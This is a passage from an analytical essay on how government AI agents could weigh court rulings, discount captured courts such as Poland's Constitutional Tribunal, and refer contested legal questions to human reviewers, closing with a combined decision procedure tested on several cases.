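(0.75(1 − c) + c) / (0.25(1 − c) + c).

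A ruling for the government multiplies the odds by 3 when c, the probability that the court is captured, is 0, by 1.4 when c is 0.5, and by 1.05 when c is 0.9. A ruling against the government divides the odds by 3 whatever c is, because a captured court would not have issued it. That effect would be a little weaker if a captured court sometimes ruled against the government to appear independent.

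The probability c also depends on the case. A government that controls a court may not care who wins a dispute over an unpaid bill. V-Dem's scores describe a country's courts in general, so they are a poor guide to a single judge or an ordinary dispute.

### The capture of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal decides whether laws are constitutional. The lower house of parliament elects its 15 judges, who take an oath before the president. Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, traces the conflict to the autumn of 2015, when a parliament led by the centrist Civic Platform elected five judges in its last weeks. The right-wing party Law and Justice then won the election, refused to recognise any of the five and elected five judges of its own, whom President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the party, swore in.

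In December 2015 the Tribunal, which still consisted mostly of judges appointed earlier, ruled that the outgoing parliament had filled three of the seats lawfully but had no right to fill the other two. Law and Justice had therefore elected three judges to seats that were already taken. The party kept them on the Tribunal anyway, and Poles came to call them *dublerzy*, or understudies. A year later Julia Przyłębska, another of the party's choices, became the Tribunal's president after an irregular vote. The judges received notice of the meeting on the day it took place. One could not attend, and eight of the 14 present refused to vote because they wanted to wait for the absent judge.

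The ordinary courts changed too. Under a 2017 law, parliament rather than judges has chosen the judicial members of the National Council of the Judiciary, which proposes new judges. More than 3,000 judges, about 30% of the total, later got their posts on its recommendation. Polish law prohibited courts from examining whether these appointments were lawful.

The Law and Justice government defended its actions by arguing that the outgoing parliament had tried to entrench its influence after losing power. The Tribunal's own ruling on two of the five seats partly supported that complaint. The party also argued that its 2015 appointments were lawful, that the Tribunal exceeded its powers by judging them, and that the judges' assemblies had validly chosen the Tribunal's later presidents. In a 2018 white paper, the government added that the judiciary had never properly broken with the communist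 era, that it was slow and unaccountable, and that politicians help choose judges in other democracies.

This is partly persuasive, because political appointment alone is not evidence of capture. But the argument doesn't justify giving judges seats that others already lawfully held, or preventing courts from examining how a judge was appointed. An AI could check both of these procedural matters.

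### How the European courts responded

Poland has accepted the authority of two international courts. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights, and the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg applies EU law. Both had to decide when a court's irregular composition affects its judgments.

Xero Flor, a Polish turf grower, complained to the Constitutional Tribunal after the state paid only part of the compensation it wanted for damage by wild animals. A panel that included an understudy judge dropped the case. In *Xero Flor v. Poland* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg held unanimously that this judge's participation violated the company's right to a "tribunal established by law". The Tribunal's head replied that the Strasbourg court had no legal basis for issuing the ruling, according to Notes from Poland (2021).

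Later that year the Tribunal declared parts of the EU treaties, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, incompatible with the Polish constitution. It also held that national courts could not review how judges had been appointed. The European Commission sued Poland, and the Court of Justice did not decide the case until the end of 2025.

Before that, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-225/22* (2025) dealt with a dispute over crossword magazines. A chamber of Poland's Supreme Court had set aside a final 2006 judgment that barred a publisher from selling some of them, and sent the case back to a lower court. The lower court doubted that the chamber was a proper court and asked whether it still had to obey the chamber's decision. The Court of Justice answered that the lower court had to check the judges' appointments itself, and that one irregularly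 appointed judge is enough to disqualify a panel. The lower court must then treat such a panel's decision as null and void where this is necessary to uphold EU law, even if Polish legislation or the Constitutional Tribunal forbids the check.

On 18 December 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-448/23* (2025) that the Tribunal as a whole was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of the appointments of 2015 and 2016. Notes from Poland (2025) reported that a former Law and Justice prime minister called the ruling a "usurpation" of power that aimed to deprive Poland of its sovereignty.

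Verfassungsblog's *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (2026) supports the result but criticises the judges for analysing the Tribunal's rulings at length before finding that it was not a proper court. It argues that this finding should have come first, because if the Tribunal was not a court, its rulings were not judgments. The article also regrets that the judges did not say what happens to the Tribunal's past decisions, or whether their reasoning covers Bogdan Święczkowski, who succeeded Przyłębska in 2024. An AI designer would need answers to both questions.

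The next ruling was more cautious. A party to a payment dispute wanted to remove a judge whom the reshaped National Council had recommended. In March 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-521/21* (2026) held that this recommendation did not disqualify the judge, even though unsuccessful candidates had no effective way to challenge it. Courts must look at all the circumstances and decide whether the irregularities create a real risk of political interference and a reasonable doubt about the judge's independence. Verfassungsblog's *Poland's "Illegal Judges"* (2026) notes that this individual assessment applies to judges in the ordinary courts and is not necessary in courts of last resort.

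Both political camps welcomed the decision. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish politicians split over EU court ruling on disputed judges* (2026), a Law and Justice politician said it ruled out rejecting 3,000 judges wholesale, which would have caused chaos, while politicians from the governing coalition took it as a call to fix the system through legislation. An expert quoted in another Polskie Radio report objects that challenging judges merely because of when they took office harms legal certainty and helps parties delay their cases.

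The distinction also makes sense for an AI. A flawed appointment to the highest court can affect every politically important case, and no other court in the country can correct the resulting rulings on appeal. Discounting every lower-court judge from the same period would cast doubt on many thousands of divorce and debt judgments in which the government had no interest.

Sources differed widely in how soon they could have warned an AI about the appointments of December 2015.

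| Source | When it could first have warned an AI |
|---|---|
| The Tribunal's own rulings | The same month |
| V-Dem | The next annual release or the one after |
| Linzer and Staton's original series | Never, since it ended in 2012 |
| Strasbourg's ruling on one panel | May 2021 |
| Luxembourg's ruling on the whole Tribunal | December 2025 |

V-Dem publishes its data for each year early in the next, so even a prompt rating could arrive after a captured court's first year. Those who captured the court would probably use that year for their most urgent business. The Tribunal's rulings were the fastest warning, but Law and Justice disputed them. An AI would have had to decide whether to trust judges about who belongs on their own court.

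### Two governments, one tribunal

Donald Tusk's coalition, which took office in December 2023, refused to publish the Tribunal's rulings, arguing that the understudy judges and the flawed choice of its presidents had compromised the whole court. From March 2026 the coalition's majority in parliament elected eight new judges, enough for a majority on the Tribunal, but President Karol Nawrocki, a Law and Justice ally, refused to swear in five of them. The five held their own ceremonies and sent him the signed oaths.

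On 30 October the new judges entered the building amid protests, and one of them, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for 30 days. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) treats the oath as largely ceremonial and the new judges as duly elected. Eight judges then held a general assembly, which needed a two-thirds quorum. Critics counted 15 seats and said it needed ten judges. Supporters left out the two suspended leaders and the last understudy judge, which reduced the total to 12 and the quorum to eight.

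The government calls its methods "transitional justice" and says they are painful but necessary to restore the rule of law. It relies on the European rulings, and Euronews' *EU Commission* (2026) reports that the European Commission has backed parliament's right to appoint the judges. Law and Justice and the president reply that the constitution requires an oath "before the President" and that a government cannot choose which rulings to recognise. Some of their supporters compare the takeover to a coup. Szczerbiak fears a lasting "legal dualism" in which people obey only the judges their own side recognises.

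Poland's Supreme Court entered the dispute on 18 November. Notes from Poland's *Polish Supreme Court rejects government's position on Constitutional Tribunal* (2026) reports that the court accepted only judges who had sworn the oath in the president's presence, and held that Tribunal rulings take effect even if the government doesn't publish them. The government had withheld 85 rulings from publication. The justice minister answered that the court's resolution was invalid because unlawfully appointed judges had issued it.

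### Who rates the courts

An AI that weights institutions needs someone to rate them, and in Poland every domestic body that could is a party to the dispute. Polish judges could rely on the European courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg, whose authority Poland had accepted by treaty. The Law and Justice party disputes how far that authority extends, but a Polish agent that followed the crossword ruling would at least be applying law that binds Polish courts. An American agent has no comparable court above the Supreme Court, so it would have to rely on academics or its developer.

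Academic ratings have their own biases. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng found that objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little of the worldwide decline in democracy seen in expert ratings. They suggested the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem researchers replied that they found little evidence of this and that the objective indicators miss a lot. Most of V-Dem's experts are academics, whose politics may differ from those of a populist government's voters, so a party like Law and Justice would have an obvious reason to reject their scores.

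People can also tamper with ratings once something depends on them. The World Bank abandoned its influential *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after investigating irregular changes to the data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. If government AI agents obeyed only courts above a certain score, people would have far more reason to tamper with that score than with a business ranking. A campaign that lost in court could try to lower the court's score instead.

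A rater who assumed that agreeing with the government was a sign of dependence could have marked the Court down for *Brown*, because the federal government had backed the winning side. The V-Dem question avoids this mistake because it concerns what the judges sincerely thought, which an outsider has to guess.

The AI could combine ratings from bodies that do not share funders or experts, using the same formula as for briefs. It could also give more weight to facts that anyone can check, such as whether two people claim the same seat. The designer could fix the criteria before a dispute begins, as with the costs of each kind of error. If one rating drops suddenly, the AI should investigate before changing its conduct.

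The strongest objection, which would hold even if the ratings were perfect, is that a court's authority does not depend on how political scientists rate it. An AI that ignores a binding ruling because of a low score puts itself, or whoever produced the score, above the court. A rating by itself should therefore affect only the weight of rulings that do not bind the agent's principal. For example, a Polish ministry's agent could treat a German court's reasoning as better evidence than the Tribunal's on an open question of European law. The agent should refuse to apply a ruling that would otherwise bind its principal only when a court with authority over the matter has found that the body that issued it was not a proper court, and then only as far as that finding goes.

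That condition keeps the agent within the law in the crossword case, but it was not enough in November 2026. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg had found that the old Tribunal was not an independent court, but had not settled which of the new judges could sit. The Supreme Court had settled that, but some of its own chambers had failed the same European test of independence. An agent can weigh each of these statements as evidence, but the weights do not determine which institution a ministry must obey. If the agent chose one itself, it would be taking sides in a constitutional conflict.

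## Referring contested questions to humans

If a Polish ministry's AI agent can't tell which judges to obey, it could leave the choice to a person. This is escalation, the fourth design rule. Escalation gives the decision to somebody with more authority, and sometimes more knowledge, but it causes a delay and doesn't improve the AI's own estimate of the law.

A designer has to decide when the AI refers a question, who receives it, what that person sees, what the AI does while it waits, and whether the answer governs later cases.

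### When to refer

Umang Bhatt and Holli Sargeant's *When Should Algorithms Resign?* (2024) proposed algorithmic resignation and urges organisations to choose the criteria for it in advance. Resignation can be complete, as when an organisation bars its staff from seeing the AI's output, or partial, as when it only adds a disclaimer. For a legal agent, the criteria could include signals that doctrine is in transition, a list of grave acts, and the AI's low confidence in its own answer.

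Low confidence is the least reliable of these grounds for referral. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three chatbots on 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Ten of the problems concerned a 2018 statute that made courts much more willing to order people to carry out their contracts. ChatGPT got 70% of those ten right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. Across all 60 problems, the share answered wrongly with a confidence of 9 or 10 was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT. The prompt told the chatbots to answer like a Supreme Court judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence. Still, an agent that referred only the questions it doubted would not have sent most of these errors to a human.

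A confidence trigger can also treat people unequally. If an AI is less sure about people who are rare in its training data, it will refer their cases more often and they will wait longer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a sequel to the work on resignation, examines this problem. In an example from Lawfare, an agent refuses a man's request because it has learned that men commit more violent crime, when it would have granted a woman's.

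Referring every legal question to a human would make triggers unnecessary, but it would slow the agents down. O'Keefe and colleagues warned about this loss of speed, and the 2025 workshop on law-following AI took it up again. Suppose a government's agents make 100,000 decisions a day that raise a legal question, and a lawyer can review 30 a day. Reviewing them all would take more than 3,300 lawyers.

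### Courts that ask other courts

Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a national court can ask the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) what EU law means. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must ask unless the question doesn't matter to the case, the CJEU has already answered it, or the answer is so obvious that no reasonable doubt remains.

The CJEU's *Remling* (2026) concerned a Moroccan man with a Dutch wife and children who was refused a residence permit in the Netherlands. The Dutch Council of State, the last court he could appeal to, thought EU law was clear and wanted to dismiss his appeal with a standard sentence that gave no reasons. Its immigration chamber had decided 11,047 cases between 2020 and 2023, 85% of them in this summary way, and it argued that explaining each refusal to refer a question to the CJEU would take too long. The CJEU held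 that the court must state specifically which exception to the duty to refer applies and why, even if nobody has asked for a reference. A designer could likewise require an AI to explain each decision not to refer a question to humans. Writing the explanation would take an AI almost no time, and auditors could search the explanations for contested questions that it had treated as settled.

American federal courts have a similar procedure. When state law is unclear, a federal court can predict the answer, which is called an Erie guess, or in almost every state it can "certify" the question to the state's highest court. In *Lehman Brothers v. Schein* (1974), federal judges in New York had predicted that Florida law would make investors hand over profits made on a tip about a company's poor earnings. The Supreme Court sent the case back so they could consider asking Florida's highest court.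 According to *Certification Comes of Age* (2025), the justices said certifying is never obligatory but seemed "particularly appropriate" for a novel question about a distant state's unsettled law. The Florida Supreme Court then answered that the prediction was wrong.

Waiting times differ widely. The European figures below are averages for 2025 from the CJEU's annual statistics, and the American ones are single cases.

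| Question | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|
| EU reference, ordinary procedure | 16.9 months |
| EU reference, expedited procedure | 7.4 months |
| EU reference, urgent procedure | 3.4 months |
| To Louisiana's highest court, on a protest organiser's liability (2021–22) | 9 months |
| To Texas's highest court, on who could enforce an abortion law (2022) | Under 2 months |

A national court in the EU is supposed to pause its case while it waits for an answer, but it may still order protective measures, according to EIPA, a training institute for European officials. It can also pause only the parts of the case that the answer could affect and continue with the rest, according to Liakopoulos (2024), citing the CJEU ruling *BK and ZhP*.

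An agent could copy both practices. While Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal was in dispute, a payroll agent could have kept paying everyone else and put her salary into a separate account until the courts decided.

The CJEU's answer binds the court that asked, and other courts in the EU follow its interpretation. A reviewer who answers an AI's question has no such authority. But if each answer covered only one case, reviewers would keep answering the same question, and people in the same position would get different treatment. A sensible compromise is to apply the answer to similar cases until a court rules on the question or a fixed period, perhaps six months, ends.

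An AI agent cannot use either procedure itself. Only courts and tribunals can refer questions under Article 267, and American federal courts refuse to answer hypothetical questions. An agent's question would reach a judge only if somebody sued, so most referrals would have to go to someone other than a judge.

### Who should answer

| Recipient | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Knows the facts and can answer at once | Usually wants the act done and may know little law |
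| The organisation's lawyers | Know the law and the business | Work for the principal |
| The AI's developer | Sees the same question arise for many customers | Has no authority over the law, but would in effect set it for all of them |
| An outside panel | Does not depend on the principal | Somebody has to appoint and pay it |
| A court | Can settle the question | Slow, and needs a lawsuit |

Users are poor judges of an AI's legal views. *Objection Overruled!* (2024) reports experiments in which lay people rated how willing they were to act on advice about traffic, planning and property law, some written by UK lawyers and the rest by ChatGPT-4o. When participants weren't told the source, they were more willing to act on ChatGPT's advice than on the lawyers', although they could tell the two apart better than chance.

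The organisation's lawyers would notice more, but they answer to the principal, as does everyone else in the organisation. Referring a question to any of them defeats the purpose when the principal sponsors the campaign. Suppose a passport agency's agent had asked its superiors in 2025 whether to apply the president's reading of the citizenship clause. They would have said yes whether or not the reading was correct, so the agent would have learned nothing about the law. Asking would also have done some harm, because the record would have shown that a human had considered the question and approved.

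Something close to this happened in 2002, when the CIA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether it could lawfully use waterboarding and other harsh methods on a prisoner. The office, part of an administration that wanted the interrogations, approved them by defining torture very narrowly. In 2009 the next administration said it would not prosecute interrogators who had relied on that advice in good faith. The referral had protected the interrogators but not the prisoner. In fairness to in-house lawyers, a new head of the same office, Jack Goldsmith, withdrew the main opinion in 2004.

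Professional ethics do not fully solve the problem. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to help a client commit a crime, but they allow lawyers to help a client test in good faith what the law means. A campaign's lawyers can honestly say that they are testing the law in good faith.

The agent therefore needs to refer questions, at least those about grave acts, to someone the principal cannot dismiss. O'Keefe and colleagues' panel of randomly drawn judges would qualify, although it would need legislation. A company could agree by contract to an outside panel with fixed terms and published answers. For an ordinary tax question, the organisation's own lawyers are good enough, because another body can check the return later.

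### How well reviewers catch errors

An independent reviewer is of little use if they approve whatever the AI proposes, a tendency known as automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to stay aware of this tendency, but awareness alone may not help much. Scientific American describes an experiment at Boston University in which researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The students checked the summaries more often, but not the maths.

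Lawyers and courts sometimes miss fake citations, even though these should be the easiest legal errors to catch, since a reviewer only has to look them up. In one case mentioned in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), both the lawyer who filed invented cases and the trial court missed them, and the court's order relied on them until a higher court vacated it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number was growing each year. They also tested whether AI could check citations, using 1,300 excerpts from briefs into which they had inserted errors. GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors when it could search for sources, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false.

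Reviewers do better when the AI makes its work easy to check. The best evidence comes from debt cases in Los Angeles, where courts often enter a default judgment because the person sued never responded. Court lawyers there handle as many as 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

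They then built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and highlights the supporting passage in the case file. In a test with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster than those without it. The students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

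These requirements were mostly matters of fact, such as the date of the last payment. Contested doctrine is harder because the important evidence may be missing from what the reviewer sees. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) points out that a reviewer can check a citation on the page but has to redo the research to find a controlling case that the AI left out. Williams also found no body of evidence on how often people catch legal AI's errors, although New York's courts and bar associations rely on human review as the main safeguard.

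How the AI presents a question also affects how well people answer it. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which people picked the legal provision that some online content violated, with help from an AI that was wrong. One version of the AI explained its answer in the usual way, while another set out evidence for and against it. The odds of choosing the correct provision were about 11 times as high with the second version. If 30% of people chose correctly with ordinary explanations, that would mean about 82% did with evidence on both sides. People found the AI's errors hardest to spot when its provision was close to the right one, and evidence on both sides helped more with these near misses than with answers that were plainly off topic. A campaign's doctrine usually resembles a near miss, since its advocates present it as a small extension of existing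 law.

### Ten reviewers and 500 questions a day

Suppose the government with 100,000 decisions a day has its agents refer only the contested 0.5%, or 500 questions, to human reviewers. Ten reviewers who each handle 30 a day can answer 300, so the backlog grows by 200 a day. If a campaign triples the contested share to 1.5%, the agents refer 1,500 questions a day and the backlog grows by 1,200.

| | Normal | During the campaign |
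|---|---|---|
| Questions referred per day | 500 | 1,500 |
| Questions answered per day | 300 | 300 |
| Backlog after 30 working days | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| Wait for a question that arrives then | 20 working days | 120 working days |
| Reviewers needed to keep up | 17 | 50 |

Real courts have the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the CJEU's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026), the court received 889 cases in 2025 and closed 774, so its backlog grew by 115 to 1,322.

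At 30 questions a day, each reviewer has 16 minutes per question. That is short for contested doctrine, since Worledge and colleagues' research assistants needed 14.1 minutes just to check a debt case against a prepared list. Under pressure, the reviewers might speed up to the four minutes that the Los Angeles lawyers spend. They would then answer 1,200 questions a day, still too few to keep up with the campaign, and would miss more errors. A campaign that aims to halt a programme needs only a queue, while one that seeks approval may get it from hurried reviewers.

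Grouping similar questions helps most. A campaign usually raises the same few legal points repeatedly, so the 1,500 questions might contain only 60 distinct ones. Reviewers could answer one case from each group and check a random tenth of the other 1,440. That makes 204 reviews a day, within the limit of 300. The EU's General Court did something similar when it closed 404 nearly identical cases together in December 2025. Reviewers should choose each group's lead case at random, because campaigns are good at finding sympathetic ones. They should also look for facts that distinguish cases within a group, or an answer about tourists may be applied to refugees.

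Reviewers also have to sample the decisions that the agents did not refer, because an agent that has adopted a campaign's view will not recognize that the question is contested. It takes 50 days of checking 60 of these decisions a day, and finding no errors, to be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. But at 99,500 decisions a day, a rate of 0.1% would still mean about 100 errors daily, so it makes sense to sample more heavily where a mistake would do serious harm.

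Referrals about irreversible acts should go to the front of the queue. If they make up 5% of referrals, there are 25 a day in normal times and 75 during the campaign, and reviewers can answer all of them the same day. Similarly, Article 267 requires the CJEU to act "with the minimum of delay" when a case concerns a person in custody, according to training material from the Academy of European Law (ERA, 2025). Custody is easy to verify, but if the criterion were urgency in general, every campaign would call its questions urgent.

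### Authority and delay

A human reviewer may not know the law better than the AI. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a task that researchers had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. The task was to decide which state's law governed a car accident, with variations in legally irrelevant details such as which party seemed more sympathetic. GPT-5 made no errors, and the judges did significantly worse. This weakens the case for referring questions to humans to reduce mistakes, although the task had a correct answer by design and contested legal questions often don't.

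That case can be put as a formula. Let a be the AI's chance of error, h the reviewer's, L the loss from an error, and w the cost of waiting and review. Referral pays when

(a − h)L > w.

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, and an error costs $50,000, referral reduces the cost of errors by an average of $5,000 per case. If each day's delay costs $100 and the review itself costs little, referral is worthwhile with a 20-day wait, which costs $2,000. Once the campaign has lengthened the wait to 120 days, the delay costs $12,000, which is more than referral saves. If the reviewer is no more accurate than the AI, referral never saves money under these assumptions.

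The remaining reason to refer contested questions to humans is authority. A court's answer counts, even when it is a bad one, because the legal system gives courts the power to settle disputes. An official who approves a contested act can also be questioned by a legislature, sued or dismissed, and none of that works on a model. But the human's responsibility has to be more than nominal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a test called "tracing", which checks whether a system's behaviour leads back to a person who understood it and could influence it. A reviewer who has four minutes to check the AI's draft answer would probably fail this test.

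Delay also settles some outcomes before the answer arrives. In January 2022, a federal appeals court asked the Texas Supreme Court whether state licensing officials could enforce a law that banned most abortions after about six weeks. The answer took less than two months, which is quick for a certified question, but the law stayed in force throughout, and a woman who was seven weeks pregnant could not get that time back. Judges disagree about when waiting is acceptable. In a Berlin case in 2023, as the CJEU later recounted, prosecutors argued that pausing the proceedings to await the CJEU's decision would breach the duty to act quickly, and a higher court lifted the pause. An agent should therefore choose its interim conduct by comparing the harm each option would do during the expected wait, rather than doing nothing by default.

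The AI also influences the reviewer by writing the question. In the insurance case, a reviewer may answer "May Congress force people to buy a product?" differently from "May Congress regulate how people pay for healthcare?" Petrić (2024) notes that the CJEU invites national courts to propose an answer with their question. That is helpful between judges who can disagree with one another at length, but risky with a reviewer who has 16 minutes. The reviewer should first see the facts and the best argument for each side, then commit to a view, and only then see the AI's answer. Reviewers should also be free to rewrite the question, as the CJEU and American state courts often do.

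Reviewers read the same articles and briefs as everyone else, so a campaign can persuade them as it can persuade judges. They may be an easier target than the courts, since the example has only ten reviewers. Asking three reviewers instead of one helps less than it seems to, because their errors tend to be correlated, as those of several AI models do. Assigning reviewers at random and choosing them from different backgrounds would lower the correlation. Keeping their names secret would protect them from pressure but weaken the accountability that justifies asking them.

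In Poland, the agent's question about the Constitutional Tribunal would probably go to the minister, whose coalition elected the disputed judges. The minister's answer would be no more neutral than the agent's guess, but the minister would have to sign it, and Polish voters could remove the government if they thought the answer was wrong.

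## Combining the four rules and testing them on the same cases

To compare the four rules, we have to put the same questions to them and fix their settings in advance. The settings here are:

- **Anchoring.** The AI applies the precedent that was settled on the reference date and ignores every later court decision.
- **Confidence.** The AI follows binding precedent. On open questions it starts with a probability of 0.2 that the new doctrine is law and triples the odds for each ruling in favour. It acts on the doctrine above 0.5, or above 0.9 while courts disagree or a higher court is reviewing the question. It takes each country's highest court at face value.
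- **Independence.** The AI does the same with a constant threshold of 0.5, but it counts connected sources once and discounts rulings from a court that the government probably controls.
- **Referral.** The AI asks its principal's own lawyers on both days and does what they say.

| Case | New doctrine | Reference date | Decisive ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown | School boards may not assign pupils by race | 1 January 1954 | 17 May 1954 |
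| Slaughter | The president may fire FTC commissioners without cause | 19 January 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
| Barbara | Children of parents in the US unlawfully or temporarily are not citizens at birth | 19 January 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
| Polish Tribunal | Poland may set aside parts of the EU treaties, as the Tribunal held in 2021 | 1 January 2015 | 18 December 2025, by the EU's Court of Justice |

In the results, "old" and "new" refer to the doctrine the AI applies. The marks depend on the assumption that a doctrine becomes law when an independent court with authority over the question adopts it, which is close to Hart's test. For Poland, they also depend on the assumption that the Court of Justice was right about the Tribunal.

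| Case and day | Anchoring | Confidence | Independence | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 16 May 1954 | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither |
| Brown, 18 May 1954 | Old: wrongful refusal | New: neither | New: neither | Old: wrongful refusal |
| Slaughter, 28 June 2026 | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither | New: wrongful adoption |
| Slaughter, 30 June 2026 | Old: wrongful refusal | New: neither | New: neither | New: neither |
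| Barbara, 29 June 2026 | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither |
| Barbara, 1 July 2026 | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither |
| Tribunal, 17 December 2025 | Old: neither | New: wrongful adoption | Old: neither | Old: neither |
| Tribunal, 19 December 2025 | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither | Old: neither |

An AI anchored to the doctrine of January 2025 gets Slaughter wrong and Barbara right. AILA, an association of American immigration lawyers, notes that the two rulings came one day apart. The AI gave the old answer in both cases, but the justices dropped the old doctrine in Slaughter and kept it in Barbara. Its score therefore measures only how often campaigns lose. If the highest court rejected 70% of the challenges it heard, a strictly anchored AI would be right 70% of the time.

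The results in the referral column depend on who the lawyers were. The Brown entry assumes a segregationist board. Its lawyers could also have said truthfully that nothing had to change that week, because the justices put off deciding the remedy until 1955. The president's lawyers would have approved firing another FTC commissioner on 28 June 2026, when Humphrey's Executor was still binding. In Barbara, the same administration's lawyers would have had to give the right answer, since a court order already barred the government from enforcing the president's policy. The Polish ministry gives the right answer because Donald Tusk's government rejected the Tribunal. Three years earlier, a ministry under Law and Justice would probably have given the opposite answer.

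The independence column has no errors, but the test was easy. The three American cases turned on binding precedent, which the confidence rule also follows, so the weights made no difference. The Polish result depends on someone having correctly rated the Tribunal as captured. The insurance mandate, which no precedent clearly covered, would have tested the weights better.

Anchoring also benefits from hindsight in the Polish case, because the reference date falls before the dispute over the Tribunal began. With a reference date of 1 January 2022, the AI would have treated the Tribunal's 2021 rulings as settled law and kept applying them after the Court of Justice rejected them.

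### Marks that depend on a theory of law

If the Fourteenth Amendment had forbidden segregated schools since 1868, then under Sachs's test all four AIs committed wrongful refusal on 16 May 1954, even though lower courts had to give the same answer.

The results for Slaughter are even less stable. If Chief Justice Roberts is right about the history, Humphrey's was never good law under Sachs's test, and the only AI with the right answer on 28 June was the one that asked the president's lawyers. If Justice Sotomayor is right, adopting the new doctrine on 30 June was a mistake, which the anchored AI avoided. Ackerman's test also favours the anchored AI, because no popular movement had demanded the change.

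The marks for Barbara change only if one accepts the dissenters' account of the amendment. The marks for Poland depend on which court has final authority. Law and Justice holds that the Court of Justice has no authority over the Tribunal's membership. If that is right, every AI that ignored the 2021 rulings disobeyed the Polish constitution.

### How the rules affect one another

In a combined design, the anchor supplies the starting probability for the confidence rule. If a settled holding covers the question, the probability that a rival doctrine is law starts near zero, and only a statute or a binding ruling can raise it. If no holding covers it, the probability starts at 0.2 in the running example. The independence weights then determine how far each ruling moves it. With w₊ for the effective number of independent rulings in favour and w₋ for the number against, the odds are

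0.25 × 3^(w₊ − w₋).

Suppose five judges accept a new doctrine and one rejects it. If each ruling counts in full, the rulings give a lead of four and a probability of 0.95, enough to pass a threshold of 0.9. If the five rulings have a correlation of 0.2, they count as only 2.8 independent rulings, so the lead falls to 1.8 and the probability to 0.64. The AI then refers the question to a human, because 0.64 is below the threshold but still too high to ignore.

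The two rules together set a much stricter standard than either does alone. To pass 0.9, a doctrine needs an effective lead of about 3.3 rulings. But rulings with a correlation of r can never count as more than 1/r independent ones, so if the correlation is above about 0.31, no number of rulings is enough.

| Correlation between rulings | Unanimous rulings needed to pass 0.5 | Unanimous rulings needed to pass 0.9 |
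|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 2 | Never |

A designer could easily create this barrier by accident if they chose a cautious threshold and a cautious correlation separately. Both settings partly guard against the risk that judges who agree are all wrong for the same reason. An AI that already discounts rulings for correlation should therefore raise the threshold less while courts disagree.

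The probability jumps most at an earlier step, when the AI decides whether the record covers the question. A campaign that gets an old question reclassified as open raises the starting probability from near zero to 0.2 without winning a case. The government tried this in Barbara by reading the Wong Kim Ark decision narrowly, but the Supreme Court said the decision's reasoning left no room for that. An AI should read a holding together with the reasoning behind it, and if it still can't tell whether the holding applies, it should refer that question rather than assume the matter is open.

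### A combined procedure

The following procedure uses the looser kind of anchoring, which accepts binding rulings made after the reference date.

1. Obey any court order addressed to the principal.
2. Look for a settled holding in the dated record. If one covers the question and no later statute or binding ruling has displaced it, apply it and stop.
3. If a later statute or binding ruling covers the question, apply it, but wait out the lag before relying on a new permission to do grave harm. Disregard a ruling only as far as a court with authority has found that the body behind it was not a proper court. If such a finding is pending, refer the question.
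4. If nothing binding covers the question, start at 0.2, group connected sources, and calculate the probability from the weighted rulings.
5. Take the costs of the two errors from a table fixed in advance, and raise the cost of wrongful adoption while courts disagree or a higher court is reviewing the question. This gives the threshold.
6. Above the threshold, act on the new doctrine. Below both the threshold and 0.3, keep to the old one. Otherwise refer the question to someone the principal cannot dismiss, and meanwhile do whatever would cause the least harm during the expected wait.
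7. Record which step decided the question. Apply a reviewer's answer to similar cases until a court rules or six months pass.

The AI keeps the old doctrine when the probability is below 0.3, so raising an open question is not enough to send it to a reviewer. One net ruling in favour lifts the probability to 0.43, which triggers a referral if the threshold is above that.

### The procedure applied to Slaughter

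Suppose an AI agent runs the payroll for the independent agencies. In March 2025 the president fires Rebecca Slaughter, and the White House tells the agent to stop her pay. At step 2 the agent finds that Humphrey's covers FTC commissioners, so it keeps paying her.

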